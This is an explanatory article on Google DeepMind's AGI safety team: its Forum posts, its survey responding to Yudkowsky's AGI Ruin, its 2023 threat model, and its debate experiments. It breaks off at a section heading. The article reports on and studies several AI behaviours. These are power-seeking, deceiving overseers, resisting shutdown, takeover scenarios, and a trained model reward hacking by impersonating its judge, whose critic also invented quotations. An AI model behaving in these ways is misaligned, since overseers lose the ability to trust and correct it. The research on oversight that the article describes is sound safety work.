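# Google DeepMind's AGI safety team on the Alignment Forum, compared with the company blog

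## Who writes these posts, and for whom do they speak?

Google DeepMind is Google's main artificial intelligence laboratory. Its AGI Safety and Alignment Team looks for technical ways to keep very capable AI systems from causing a catastrophe. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks. Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend. The team concentrates on existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects.

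Members of the team write about this work on the Alignment Forum, a public discussion site for alignment research. Google DeepMind describes some of the same work on its official blog, where it speaks as a company. Some people write for both, so a difference between a Forum post and a blog post does not necessarily mean there is a disagreement.

### The Forum and the blog

Anyone can read the Alignment Forum, but only approved members can post there directly. Its posts also appear on LessWrong, a larger site where anyone can open an account and comment. Much of the discussion happens on the larger site. The team's August 2022 survey of its own members has 11 comments on the Forum, in the list that Vika (2022), in *DeepMind Alignment Team on Threat Models and Plans*, put together, and 37 in Vika's list as LessWrong readers see it. (Vika is the username of Victoria Krakovna, a research scientist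 on the team.)

Readers question the authors in the comments and sometimes get facts that the post left out. Under the team's 2024 summary of its work, one reader asked how many people the team had, and the answer was that anything between 30 and 50 was defensible, depending on where one drew the boundaries. Another reader criticized debate, a method in which AI systems argue opposing sides before a weaker judge. The reader asked how you could win an argument against an inventor who shows your boss a perpetual motion machine, if the boss has never heard of the conservation of energy. The team replied that the debaters can break the claim into smaller ones until they reach something the boss could check by experiment. The reader thought that no practical number of experiments would be enough without the abstractions the boss lacks, and neither side persuaded the other.

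The blog has no comment section. Google DeepMind describes its feed as a place to read about "our latest breakthroughs in cutting-edge AI research", and in mid-June 2026 the top item was about a prototype to speed up planning decisions for house-building in the UK. Safety posts appear among announcements like this, and the blog's readers may never have heard of alignment, whereas most of the Forum's readers have and many work on it.

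### The team

DeepMind has had an AGI safety team since 2016. In 2022 two groups divided the work. The Alignment Team studied how to keep AI systems from knowingly acting against their designers' wishes. The Scalable Alignment Team worked on getting capable systems to do what people want, even when people find it hard to tell what that is. One member estimated that the two teams had about 20 to 25 full-time staff in total, excluding people who worked on strategy and governance.

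By August 2024 the two had become the AGI Safety and Alignment Team. Shah, Farquhar and Dragan (2024), in *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind*, introduced it to the Forum as the company's main team for technical work on existential risk. One half, AGI Alignment, worked on topics such as interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. The other, Frontier Safety, tested models for dangerous capabilities and worked on the Frontier Safety Framework, the company's policy for running those tests and deciding on safeguards. They reported that the team grew by 39% in 2023 and another 37% in the first part of 2024. A team of 20 to 25 people growing at those rates would reach roughly 38 to 48, which agrees with the answer in the comments, though the team admitted that its way of counting was arbitrary.

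Four people led the team in 2024: Anca Dragan, Rohin Shah, Allan Dafoe and Dave Orr. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, was its executive sponsor. Dragan also ran the larger organisation the team belonged to, as well as a group doing safety training for the current Gemini models and another working on alignment to plural values and viewpoints. The 2026 posts name only one leader. Farquhar and Shah (2026) describe the team as "led by Rohin Shah" in *We're hiring! (July 2026)*. Neither that post nor that month's summary mentions Dragan, Dafoe, Orr or Legg, though this may only be for brevity.

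Many teams across Google now share Frontier Safety work with the AGI safety team, Shah and Farquhar (2026) write in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*. In August 2026, Google decided to move a separate 90-person AI responsibility team out of DeepMind and into its global affairs division, according to Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*.

The three researchers named most often have quite different presences on the Forum. Shah earned a PhD at UC Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, on systems that learn to assist a user without knowing at first what the user wants, and wrote the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of research in the field. Krakovna co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from technology. She wrote or co-wrote ten of the 14 posts in her list of the team's writing, and Shah nine. Dragan, who is also an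 associate professor at UC Berkeley, wrote none of them, and her own Forum page holds only one post, the 2024 summary. Outsiders who follow the team on the Forum therefore learn largely what Krakovna and Shah have chosen to write up.

The main posts are these:

- **13 May 2022:** Shah and Geoffrey Irving advertise jobs on the Alignment and Scalable Alignment teams.
- **12 August 2022:** Krakovna publishes eight team members' opinions on arguments that AGI will destroy humanity.
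- **1 November 2022:** Zac Kenton, Shah and six colleagues set out how they think AI could lead to catastrophe.
- **2023:** Krakovna and Shah share slides on the alignment team's strategy.
- **20 August 2024:** Shah, Farquhar and Dragan summarise the work of 2023 and early 2024.
- **2025:** A hiring post with a long set of answers to doubts about the company, a short course on AGI safety, and a post on detecting AI systems that scheme against their developers.
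- **July 2026:** Shah and Farquhar summarise the two years since the last summary, with a hiring post alongside.

The July 2026 summary is the newest entry in the Forum's list of the team's posts, though individual members may have posted since.

### Whose opinions?

Krakovna's 2022 survey represents the narrowest group. It reports what eight people on the alignment team thought, without saying who gave which answer, and includes a disclaimer that these are "our own opinions". They don't represent DeepMind as a whole or its wider community of safety researchers.

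A year later, the 2023 slides represented a larger group. Krakovna and Shah presented them as the views of the alignment team, "not officially endorsed by DeepMind", and as work in progress. Even so, some readers took the original title to mean that the slides covered all the team's thinking about its plan. Krakovna and Shah changed the title and added a note that they had meant to offer "partial communication rather than no communication".

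The 2024 and 2026 summaries have no such disclaimer. Both open with the question "Who are we?" and answer it by naming a unit of the company. In 2024 Shah and colleagues were writing about company policy they had made themselves, and were excited that "our small team led the Google-wide strategy" on the Frontier Safety Framework. It would have been odd to add that none of this represented Google DeepMind. But the lack of a disclaimer doesn't mean that the company endorsed the summaries, and neither says that the company adopted the judgements in it.

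The team had also become more unified. In 2022 a commenter on an outsider's overview of the field warned that one could describe the agendas of particular people on DeepMind's safety teams, but that there was no "unified agenda". By July 2026 Farquhar and Shah were telling applicants in a hiring post that the team wanted all its work to feed into one overall approach. Using "we" for the team would have been misleading in 2022 but was now more or less accurate, though they also mentioned "significant disagreement within the team on the details and the best plan".

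The "we" in these posts may also partly reflect Shah's own views. In the 2025 hiring post, which he wrote partly in the first person singular, Shah guessed that his views drove about half of the team's choice of projects, through formal authority, persuasion and deference. He called the figure "completely made up", but it is still a reason not to read the summaries as a poll of the team. Only the 2022 survey resembles one, and it covers eight people.

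Members express their personal views elsewhere. Krakovna gave an interview about her 2022 posts, with a note that it presented her views and not DeepMind's. Shah explained his own position at length in an interview recorded in December 2025 with Wiblin, a host of the 80,000 Hours podcast. He thinks catastrophic misalignment is plausible but unlikely, and that the harder problem is getting safety work implemented amid the competing constraints of an AI company.

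The blog also uses "we", but for a different speaker, so readers who move between the two sites can't tell from the pronoun alone who is speaking. In an April post, Google DeepMind (2025) wrote that "we're designing AI systems that are easier to understand", where "we" meant the company. The same post then mentions the AGI Safety Council, a company body that Legg leads.

### Medium and Substack

The team also has a channel between the Forum and the company blog. For years it was DeepMind Safety Research, a Medium page where the safety researchers posted articles for people who do not follow the Forum. By July 2026 the team had a Substack newsletter, which it called new. The order of publication has also changed. The team published its 2024 summary on the Forum in August and a second version in October. It published the 2026 summary on Substack first, then cross-posted it to the Forum.

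The October 2024 version is now on the Substack, but that newsletter was new in 2026, so the text must have appeared somewhere else first, most likely on the Medium page. It differs very little from the Forum original, which shows that the team thought a wider audience needed few changes. In the Forum post, the team wanted to share its recent outputs "with the AF community"; the October version omits those words. Both versions mention outside criticism of the Frontier Safety Framework, but only the Forum post links to an example. At the end of the Forum post, the team thanks readers "for holding us to high standards for our work, epistemics, and actions" and looks forward to sharing more of its thoughts "with you". In the October version, the team still looks forward to sharing more, but the thanks and the words "with you" are gone.

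The second version keeps the substance of the first. In October, Shah and colleagues still concede that the critics were right to say the framework contains no commitments, and still write that their hope of improving safety through a better understanding of training "has mostly not panned out". They did not simplify the technical passages, so a newcomer would find the second version as hard as the first.

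The same small adjustment appears in 2026, in the other direction. On Substack, the team offers "another recap of our recent work". On the Forum, it describes the recap as being for "the AGI safety community" and refers to the previous update it made "here". Substack also allows public replies. A systems integration engineer who was unsure of fitting any of the open jobs replied to the July summary, proposing to derive all of alignment from the aim of maximising human autonomy. This is only one comment, but it suggests that the newsletter reaches people outside the field.

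### Review before publication

Neither Google DeepMind nor its AGI safety team has said publicly whether anyone at the company checks these posts before they go up. The available evidence concerns research papers and employment contracts.

Nearly everything reported about DeepMind's rules on publishing papers comes from one *Financial Times* story of 1 April 2025. The newspaper spoke to seven current and former DeepMind scientists, who described stricter vetting and more bureaucracy, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). "Strategic" papers on generative AI had to wait six months, and researchers often had to convince several staff members that a paper was worth publishing, according to the extract in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025). DeepMind responded that the rules tell researchers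 early on what they can publish, which avoids wasted effort, and that it still publishes hundreds of papers a year, according to a summary at joshuaberkowitz.us.

Researchers told the newspaper that the company had held back work showing its own models in a poor light, as well as work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models, according to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. Safety researchers spend much of their time finding faults in models, so a strict rule against publishing such work would leave them little to publish. The company cannot have applied the rule that strictly to this team, because Shah and Farquhar list a published finding that Gemini may behave worse when it recognises that it is being evaluated.

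The Forum summaries mostly describe papers, so any review of the papers also shapes the summaries, whether or not anyone reviews the posts themselves. In 2026 Shah and Farquhar wrote that most of their work on mitigations was unpublished and that their recent experiments on debate had not come out yet. They gave no reason. A reply under the 2024 summary did give one for a related gap: putting existing safety techniques into practice is mainly operational work and does not lend itself to papers. The team has come closest to discussing internal obstacles in the 2025 hiring post, where Shah, answering a question about productivity, agreed that the company's bureaucracy causes delays and "sometimes tries to block things for silly reasons". He added that the team escalates when something matters, but he did not mention publication.

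Google DeepMind's employment contracts became news in November 2026. 24 Канал's *Працівники Google кажуть, що їм заборонили розповідати правду про ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian account of a *Washington Post* story, reports that many staff at the London laboratory had to sign a promise not to criticise the company to get the job. Researchers wanted Google to remove the clauses, which they said could silence warnings about AI, according to International Business Times' *Google AI Researchers Want Google to Remove Contract Clauses* (2026). Google replied that it does not hold former staff to the clause and that new recruits now sign a different contract. Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026) reports that the older agreements remain in dispute.

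At least one former member of the team has criticised the company at length. Alex Turner, whose research there included ways of steering a model's behaviour from the inside, published *Why I Left Google DeepMind* on a personal website. The essay describes trying and failing to stop Google's AI deal with the Pentagon, and names senior colleagues. This fits Google's statement about former staff, but it is little evidence of what a current employee in London could safely write. Nobody has reported that a clause or a reviewer changed a Forum post, though the post itself would probably not show such a change.

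## What did the team say in 2022 and 2023 about AI catastrophe and its own plan?

In June 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), published *AGI Ruin*, a list of 43 numbered points on why building AGI would probably kill everyone. DeepMind's alignment team responded to it twice. In August eight members rated his points one by one. In March 2023 Krakovna and Shah set out a plan and explained where it agreed with the list.

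### Yudkowsky's list

Yudkowsky's standard for success was low. He would accept an AGI that carried out a huge, useful task with less than a 50% chance of killing over a billion people. He also didn't think alignment was impossible in principle, and guessed that people could build an aligned superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability, in about six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future.

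Yudkowsky is pessimistic because developers have to make AI safe now, and on the first try. He argued that at some point a developer will run a system capable of killing everyone. Safety methods developed on weaker systems will have to work on it the first time, because nobody would be left to fix a failure. Time is also limited because chips are everywhere and algorithms keep improving. He expected that two years after the leading developer could destroy the world, five others could as well.

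Points 1 to 9 cover this strategic situation, points 10 to 36 are technical, and points 37 to 43 are mostly complaints about the field of AI safety.

### How the survey worked

The team wanted to find out which of these arguments worried it most and what they meant for its work. Krakovna published the results in *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* (2022). Respondents rated each argument from agree to disagree, with "unclear" in the middle, and some added comments. Krakovna sorted the ratings in each row from agree to disagree, so a column doesn't show one person's answers. Readers can see how opinion was spread on each argument, but not whether the people who doubted one also doubted another.

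Krakovna also admitted that the scale was flawed and thought two separate scores would have been better. People often agreed with a claim as worded but disagreed about how much it added to the risk. They had only one score to express both, so many chose something in the middle. Point 26, for example, is that catching a medium-strength AI planning to kill us wouldn't tell us how to build a stronger one that isn't planning to. One respondent mostly agreed but added that such a discovery would "massively" change the position we are in, which a table of scores can't show.

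### Where the team agreed with Yudkowsky

The team mostly agreed with point 2, that an unaligned AI of sufficiently high capability could easily take over. Yudkowsky's usual illustration is an AI that emails DNA sequences to a laboratory and gets someone to mix the proteins that come back, to build microscopic machines that kill everyone at once. One respondent doubted this mechanism but thought a text channel might be enough for a takeover if many people deferred to the AI's advice and nobody was careful. Another agreed with the point but said it depended heavily on the words "sufficiently high".

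They also mostly agreed with point 16, on inner misalignment, which says that training a system on an objective doesn't make the system adopt that objective as its own. Yudkowsky compares this to evolution, which selected humans only for passing on their genes, yet humans invented contraception. Only one comment was published, and its writer was less convinced than the team was overall. The writer accepted that inner alignment doesn't happen automatically, but thought that training towards an objective usually does push a system's goals in that direction.

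Point 23 is about corrigibility, a system's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down. Yudkowsky argues that corrigibility conflicts with consequentialist reasoning (choosing actions for their results), because a switched-off system can't achieve anything. MIRI had tried and failed to write a formula for an agent that would allow its own shutdown without seeking it. The team mostly agreed with Yudkowsky, but their agreement was more limited than it seems. One respondent accepted the claim but rejected his further view that every capable system tends towards pure consequentialism. Another thought developers could avoid building systems that were consequentialist to that degree.

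Point 8 also got broad agreement. Yudkowsky holds that a system good at the problems we want solved will readily become good at problems we'd rather it left alone, just as nobody can build a car that is able to drive only on one street. (His own version has red cars and blue cars.)

### Pivotal acts and other disagreements

The dispute over point 6 shows how much depended on wording. Yudkowsky reasons that a cautious developer who builds only weak, safe AI hasn't solved anything, because a careless one will build something stronger a few months later. He concludes that someone has to use a powerful AGI to stop everyone else, which he calls a "pivotal act". His stock example is destroying all the world's GPUs, the chips that AI runs on. He says he wouldn't recommend this and uses it only to indicate how powerful the AI would have to be. He thinks an AI that powerful would be dangerous in itself,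 so nobody can avoid the harder problem of making such an AI safe.

The team thought that somebody had to end the "acute risk period", the time during which a developer could build an AGI that destroys the world. But it mostly disagreed that this required a pivotal act, in which a few people end the period with a single unilateral move.

Respondents with similar views gave different ratings depending on how they read "pivotal act". One mostly agreed with point 6, but thought "act" sounded too fast and that a strategy people could understand, carried out at human speed, would probably be enough. Another chose "unclear" because they thought humans could end the risk period without an AGI. A third disagreed only if the term meant a discrete action that radically changes the situation. Point 7 holds that no weak AI could perform a pivotal act, and one person agreed with it only under that same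 narrow definition.

The respondent who left the most hostile comment disputed more than definitions. They thought there were better uses for an AGI, such as explaining the risks, improving regulation or speeding up alignment research. They also thought Yudkowsky had the politics backwards in picturing a tiny group saving the world. They expected a tiny group to want a dangerously ambitious AGI and most of the world to prefer more limited systems.

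A real disagreement remained once the terms were clear. Yudkowsky had considered gentler uses of AI and thought they wouldn't stop a rival laboratory from destroying the world six months later. A reader asked whether the team doubted that pivotal acts were needed or disliked what the idea might encourage. Krakovna said both, but mainly the doubt. Another team member said they didn't expect other strategies to eliminate the risk, only to reduce it more than attempts at a pivotal act would.

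The team's other main disagreements were with points 24, 39 and 42. In point 24, Yudkowsky distinguishes a "sovereign" AI, which wants exactly what humanity would want on reflection and can safely ignore human objections, from a corrigible AI, which doesn't share all our values but accepts correction. He considers both unworkable and accuses people of hiding the difficulty by switching between them. The team replied that it saw little of this confusion, that it was working on corrigible systems, and that the difficulties might be surmountable.

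In point 39, Yudkowsky said he didn't know how to teach others to notice lethal problems without him pointing them out. Most of the team thought people could make progress without coming up with every argument themselves, and one respondent noted that every existing research field works this way. In point 42, Yudkowsky argued that a world that was going to survive would probably have a plan by now. The team didn't think survival required the kind of plan he seemed to have in mind.

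### Where the team was split

Opinions varied most on how the world would respond and how AI would develop. On point 4, that the world can't simply decide not to build AGI, several respondents thought global cooperation would be very hard but not hopeless. One suggested that an agreement among Western laboratories might provide enough time.

The team also split on Yudkowsky's point 21, that an AI's capabilities will generalize further than its alignment. He means that an AI entering new situations will stay competent but may not keep the goals its developers wanted. Failed predictions correct an AI's false beliefs but don't correct bad goals in the same way. One respondent mostly agreed but was somewhat hopeful because humans do manage to extend their values to new circumstances.

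Even the individual ratings weren't very firm. A reader told the team it was probably wrong to doubt point 33, the claim that an AI's concepts will be utterly alien. One respondent replied that they couldn't remember their rating, but that the point now felt like an "unclear". The respondent expected many alien concepts but also familiar ones, perhaps including a concept of deceiving humans, which researchers might be able to find inside the model.

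Krakovna traced these splits to questions about whether capabilities would increase smoothly, whether AI would become useful for alignment research before it became good at advanced deception, and how hard it would be to avoid building strongly consequentialist systems. These questions led to suggestions that the team monitor capabilities better, do more interpretability work, limit what systems know about their own situation, and help developers cooperate.

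### The 2023 threat model

Krakovna and Shah's slides of 7 March 2023 came from a talk Krakovna gave at SERI MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers. The original title, which they later changed, was "DeepMind alignment team's strategy".

They expected AGI to come from larger versions of existing models, fine-tuned with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards answers that people rate highly. Such a system would plausibly pursue goals coherently in new situations. At some point it would also understand its own position, for instance that it was a program and that people were training it. If AI did cause an existential catastrophe, they thought the most likely course was this:

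1. **Training goes wrong in one of two ways, or both.** In specification gaming, the system meets the literal objective in a way its designers didn't want. Shah gave an example in a later interview with 80,000 Hours: a model writes tests that are easy to pass, then code that passes them. In goal misgeneralization the feedback is correct, but the system learns a different goal that happened to fit it, and pursues that goal competently in new situations. Krakovna and Shah thought this was the slightly larger source of risk.
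2. **The system starts to seek power**, because power helps with almost any goal. They expected this to arise mainly during RLHF, which tends to make models more goal-directed.
3. **Nobody notices.** The system behaves well in order to deceive its overseers, and researchers can't yet read its internal reasoning well enough to catch it.
4. **Decision-makers don't understand in time**, even if there are warning signs.

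Krakovna and Shah described the most likely route to an AI catastrophe if one were to happen, and said they were uncertain how likely that route was in absolute terms.

They also compared their position with Yudkowsky's list. They wrote to reflect the plan rather than the average survey respondent's views, which may be why they took a side in the slides on points that had divided the team.

| Yudkowsky's point | Survey, August 2022 | Slides, March 2023 |
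|---|---|---|
| #4: the world can't just decide not to build AGI | Split | Disagree; cooperation to avoid or slow AGI is possible |
| #6: a pivotal act is necessary | Mostly disagreed | Disagree, but the acute risk period has to end somehow |
| #8: capabilities spread beyond the intended tasks | Mostly agreed | Agree |
| #16: training doesn't give a system the intended goal | Mostly agreed | Agree |
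| #21: capabilities generalize further than alignment | Split | Possibly |
| #23: corrigibility conflicts with consequentialism | Mostly agreed | Agree |
| #24: sovereign and corrigible AI are both unworkable | Mostly disagreed | Disagree that corrigibility is unsolvable |
| #30: no output that humans can check is powerful enough to save the world | Split | Some trade-off, but no fundamental obstacle |

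### The plan

Krakovna and Shah pictured training as a path through a space of possible models. In their picture, the path leads by default to highly capable models that cause catastrophic harm. The team hoped to find a key point on the path, such as one where training rewards deception, and use an alignment technique there to redirect training towards capable, safe models.

They divided the work into "components", which help build an aligned system, and "enablers", which help people see whether it is working. One component was amplified oversight (also called scalable oversight), which uses AI to help people judge outputs they couldn't judge well alone. It includes debate and Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot trained on human feedback. Other components were feedback on how a system reaches an answer as well as on the answer itself, deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour, and work against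 goal misgeneralization. A reader who liked the plan overall complained that "mitigating goal misgeneralization" sounded more like the problem than a piece of research.

The enablers included interpretability, repeated questioning of a model to find inconsistencies, tests for dangerous capabilities, and ways to predict sudden jumps in ability. The Scalable Alignment Team mostly worked on components, while the Alignment Team and a Strategy & Governance team mostly worked on enablers.

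OpenAI's plan had similar components. Krakovna and Shah were less confident that these would work by default, so they relied more on the enablers. OpenAI also intended to use AI tools for much of its alignment research. DeepMind's alignment team made this a smaller part of its plan and expected other people to build the tools.

The plan depended on several hopes. The team hoped the worst outcomes would come from systems that in some sense "know" they are doing something their developers don't want, so it could aim its techniques at that case. It hoped to apply those techniques while training could still produce either an aligned or a misaligned model, so they wouldn't have to withstand a misaligned superintelligence. It also hoped that interpretability, though hard, would be possible, and that researchers could train a model against their own safety techniques to see whether it learned to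 fool them. If it did, they would at least have a demonstration to show decision-makers.

They also thought the game was "skewed in our favour", because developers can restart training, choose all the data and perhaps examine or change a model's goals. A reader objected that the model only has to "win" once. A commenter replied that humans, too, only need to win once, by building an aligned sovereign that ends the acute risk period, but didn't expect anyone to build one while humans were still doing much of the alignment work. The commenter also didn't expect a single misaligned AI to take over, and instead pictured many AI systems that could seize control together but not separately. In that case neither side would win through a single system, which somewhat weakens the objection. But the plan depends on catching such a group of systems in time, and the reply doesn't show that the team would.

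Another reader asked what would stop a safe model from becoming dangerous later. Krakovna and Shah expected an aligned model to want to keep its goals, though it would need human help to apply them correctly in new situations.

### What Krakovna and Shah thought later

In a retrospective comment on the survey, Krakovna guessed that the team's views were about the same or had moved somewhat further from Yudkowsky's, but she hadn't rerun the survey and said she didn't really know. By then, the team was working on basically everything in the survey's list of implications.

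Her own views had become a little more hopeful. Progress on AI governance had made her more optimistic about cooperation. Models seemed a bit less capable of deception than of helping with alignment, though she warned that this could change. She also found large language models "surprisingly non-consequentialist" for their ability, which matters because the 2023 threat model requires a system that plans towards its own ends. In a separate comment, she still endorsed the view that specification gaming and goal misgeneralization could lead to power-seeking, but was unsure whether language models would become goal-directed enough for the deception step.

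In the December 2025 interview with Wiblin, Shah explained why he didn't expect a catastrophe. He thought reinforcement learning might well teach a model to deceive people, but developers would run it on tasks lasting a week or a month at most, so the model would most naturally learn to grab a high score within that time. Taking over the world makes sense only for a much longer-term goal. Short-term cheating might grow into such a goal, but Shah saw no argument that it would do so by default. He accepted Yudkowsky's case that misaligned goals were plausible, but couldn't see how Yudkowsky got from there to "extremely likely". This is consistent with the 2023 slides, which described how a catastrophe would happen and left open how probable it was.

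Readers pushed back in the comments on *Rohin Shah on AGI safety*, a LessWrong post of the transcript. One argued that Shah was reassured by today's AI even though he expected AI to change fundamentally before it became dangerous. This is only partly fair, because Shah had told 80,000 Hours that success in aligning current models is weak evidence about future ones. The problems that first worried him haven't arrived, and he is optimistic more because he expects to see them early enough to work on them. He conceded that an AI might hide its intentions until it was strong enough to succeed, and that safety methods would have to cope with this.

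Shah has also kept the team's old scepticism about point 42. In *rohinmshah's Shortform* on LessWrong, after Gemini 3 came out, he denied that it makes sense to "have a plan" in the way the alignment community uses the phrase. His own plan, if he had one, was to forecast capabilities and risks some way ahead, work out how to deal with them, and repeat. A reader replied that big, important projects normally have a roadmap. Shah said that in his experience this was true of projects of up to about ten person-years of research, but not of large and complex ones.

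In the same thread, he thought the sensible version of the warning that "you only get one try" is that safety methods must at some point transfer from AIs that can't take over to AIs that can. He considered that step much smaller than the one from Gemini 3 to superintelligence.

### A reappraisal from outside in 2026

On 19 April 2026, a LessWrong user called lc, who isn't an alignment researcher or a member of the team, reassessed Yudkowsky's points in *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026*. Several of the verdicts match the team's from 2022. lc thought governments could stop AI development for more than two years if they were serious about it, and that the term "pivotal act" made readers overestimate how powerful an AI had to be to help. lc also complained that Yudkowsky's argument depended mostly on phrases like "sufficiently powerful", which is similar to what the survey respondent had said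 about point 2.

But lc rejected point 8, which the team had accepted. lc argued that companies were spending billions of dollars on training for particular skills, and that models improved at those skills much faster than at others. If so, developers might get a lot of help with safety research from an AI that was still bad at taking over the world. Commenters disputed this. One pointed out that models had become best at software and AI research, the skills a cautious person would want to hold back, and that each new generation tends to improve at nearly everything.

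lc was torn about corrigibility because the theoretical argument seemed sound, yet the AI agents of April 2026 accepted new instructions halfway through a task without resisting. A commenter thought it was too early to tell, since these agents weren't very coherent and might resist more as they became more coherent. Shah's caution about current models also applies here, because an agent that couldn't take over if it tried is a poor test of how an agent that could take over would behave.

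## What do the team's research reports say about results, failures and changes of plan?

In August 2024 the team had three main bets: amplified oversight, frontier safety testing, and interpretability, which the team hoped would help with the other two. In that month's summary, Shah and colleagues described each project and explained what had gone wrong with several of them.

### Smaller projects that disappointed

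Tracr is a tool that turns a known algorithm into the weights of a transformer, the kind of network behind language models. Researchers know exactly what such a model computes, so they can check whether an interpretability method describes it correctly. Few people used Tracr, because its models are quite different from models that learn from data. The team had known about this risk but hoped it would matter less.

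The team studied grokking, in which a network gets nearly everything right on its training examples but becomes good at new examples only after much more training. The team explained this by the efficiency of the competing circuits inside the network, and correctly predicted several new phenomena from the explanation. But the safety benefits it had hoped for mostly didn't come. The team stopped investing in this kind of research, though it said it would love to see others do more.

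Two other projects fell short of their goals. One tried to work out how a model recalls facts, neuron by neuron, but only ruled out some simple explanations. The other tried to show that a language model has many "truth-like" features, including some that track what other people believe. A common hope in late 2022 was that there are only a few, and that researchers could check them all to find what the model believes. The team found enough of these features to make several methods for finding a model's beliefs give wrong results, but it didn't produce the convincing demonstration it wanted, probably because its model was too weak.

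None of these projects was central to the plan. Debate was, since it was the team's main approach to amplified oversight.

### Debate in theory

The idea behind debate is that a lie is harder to defend than the truth against an equally able opponent, so training systems to win debates should also train them to be honest.

If both debaters play perfectly, a judge with modest computing time can settle any problem in PSPACE, a class that computer scientists believe contains problems far too hard for the judge to solve alone. Real AI systems don't play perfectly, and a dishonest debater can exploit this by breaking an easy problem into many hard pieces, one of which contains the error. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem. For example, a debater arguing that a large composite number is prime can divide the possible factors into ranges and claim that none contains a factor. One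 of these claims is false, but if the number is too hard to factor, neither debater can tell which.

By 2024 the team had a version called doubly-efficient debate, in which an honest debater with limited computing power can win even against an opponent with unlimited power. But the honest debater's work still grew with the length of an argument that a human could judge. The team wanted it to grow only with the length of an argument that an AI could judge, which could be much shorter.

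The team proposed a way around obfuscation in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). The second debater estimates how likely each piece is to be true, instead of having to find the false one. The first debater must then say which estimate is unreasonable. It can't do this if it has hidden the error so well that neither debater can find it.

### The 2024 debate experiments

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) report the experiments behind the 2024 summary in full in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. They used nine sets of questions with two possible answers each. In some sets, the debaters could read and quote from an article that the judge couldn't see. In the others, which included mathematics and logic, the judge had the same information as the debaters but was usually a weaker model. The researchers prompted the models to debate, without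 training them to do so, and measured how often the judge chose the right answer.

Shah and colleagues reported that the results fell short of theory in three ways:

- When the judge couldn't see the article, debate should have worked about as well as handing the article over. It worked significantly worse.
- When the judge had the same information as the debaters, weak judges did no better with a debate than by answering alone.
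- Stronger debaters made the judge only slightly more accurate. The team wrote that "we really need to make this be the case" if debate is to succeed in the long run.

The paper reports slightly better results for debate than the summary does. On the text questions where nothing was hidden from the judge, GPT-3.5 was a significantly better judge with debates than without them. Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no significant difference, and Gemma 7B, the weakest judge, did worse with debates. The first result in the paper, which the summary leaves out, is that debate beat "consultancy" on every task. In consultancy, one AI argues for an answer while the judge asks it questions. Kenton and colleagues thought consultancy was probably easy to beat, because the consultant had to argue for the wrong answer half the time.

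A more useful comparison for training lets the AI choose its own answer. Kenton and colleagues found that when the AI chose wrongly, judges noticed much more often if an opponent argued back. With an opponent, judges were also a bit less likely to accept a right answer.

The team blamed the judges for most of the shortfall, because the debaters' arguments seemed quite good. It planned to train the judges to imitate human judges better, then train the debaters.

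### What happened when the team trained the debaters

The debate experiments that were still unpublished in July 2026 came out a month later in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026). In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), an AI judge scores a model's answers and the model is trained to get high scores. Reward hacking, a form of specification gaming, here means getting those scores by fooling the judge. In a post with the same title, Brown-Cohen and Kenton explained that this matters outside mathematics because people want a coding agent to write maintainable code, and no automatic test fully checks for that.

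The researchers trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition-style mathematics problems, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge. They had the correct answers but used them only for measurement. When the model simply submitted solutions, it soon learned to cheat by inserting remarks that impersonated the judge. By 60% of the way through training, it did so almost every time. Scores rose even though accuracy fell, and the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

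In the debate version, the same model also played a critic, which earned reward by persuading the judge that the solution was wrong. The judge stayed reliable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% when the researchers trained on the true answers, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. That gain is small, but accuracy then stayed near its peak, which matters more because researchers wouldn't know when to stop training on tasks where nobody can check the answers.

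This worked only after the researchers limited how much the critic could write. In early runs without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. They think this is probably what debate training does by default. A limit of up to 150 words prevented the runaway length but left the critic less room to explain a subtle mistake. With a deliberately weakened judge, the critic invented quotations and the judge often believed them. The researchers left the judge untrained, so they haven't tested the first half of the 2024 plan here.

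Two outside studies from 2026 bear on the team's view that the judges were the weak point. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested five pairs of models on code and logic puzzles, and debate helped in three. In those three pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections instead of just summarising them. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairs are too few to establish a rule.

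The other study, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), used human judges as well as AI ones. It found that people's accuracy rose from 41.3% before a debate to 57.6% after it. Results for AI judges were mixed. GPT-5.2 improved by more than five points, while Claude Sonnet 4 appeared to get worse. These results support the team's diagnosis, though 57.6% on questions with two possible answers is far from reliable oversight. They are less encouraging for the team's experiments, in which AI models do all the judging.

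### Three bets and no complete plan

Shah and colleagues wrote in 2024 that even perfect oversight during training might not prevent goal misgeneralization. They thought preventing it would need other work, such as adversarial training, monitoring and better estimates of a model's uncertainty. They also admitted that the three bets "do not necessarily add up to a systematic way of addressing risk".

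Krakovna and Shah's 2023 slides presented a plan with named parts. A year and a half later, the team was revising its approach and mapping out the risks to see what it had missed. That work led to a 2025 paper on technical AGI safety.

### The test of sparse autoencoders

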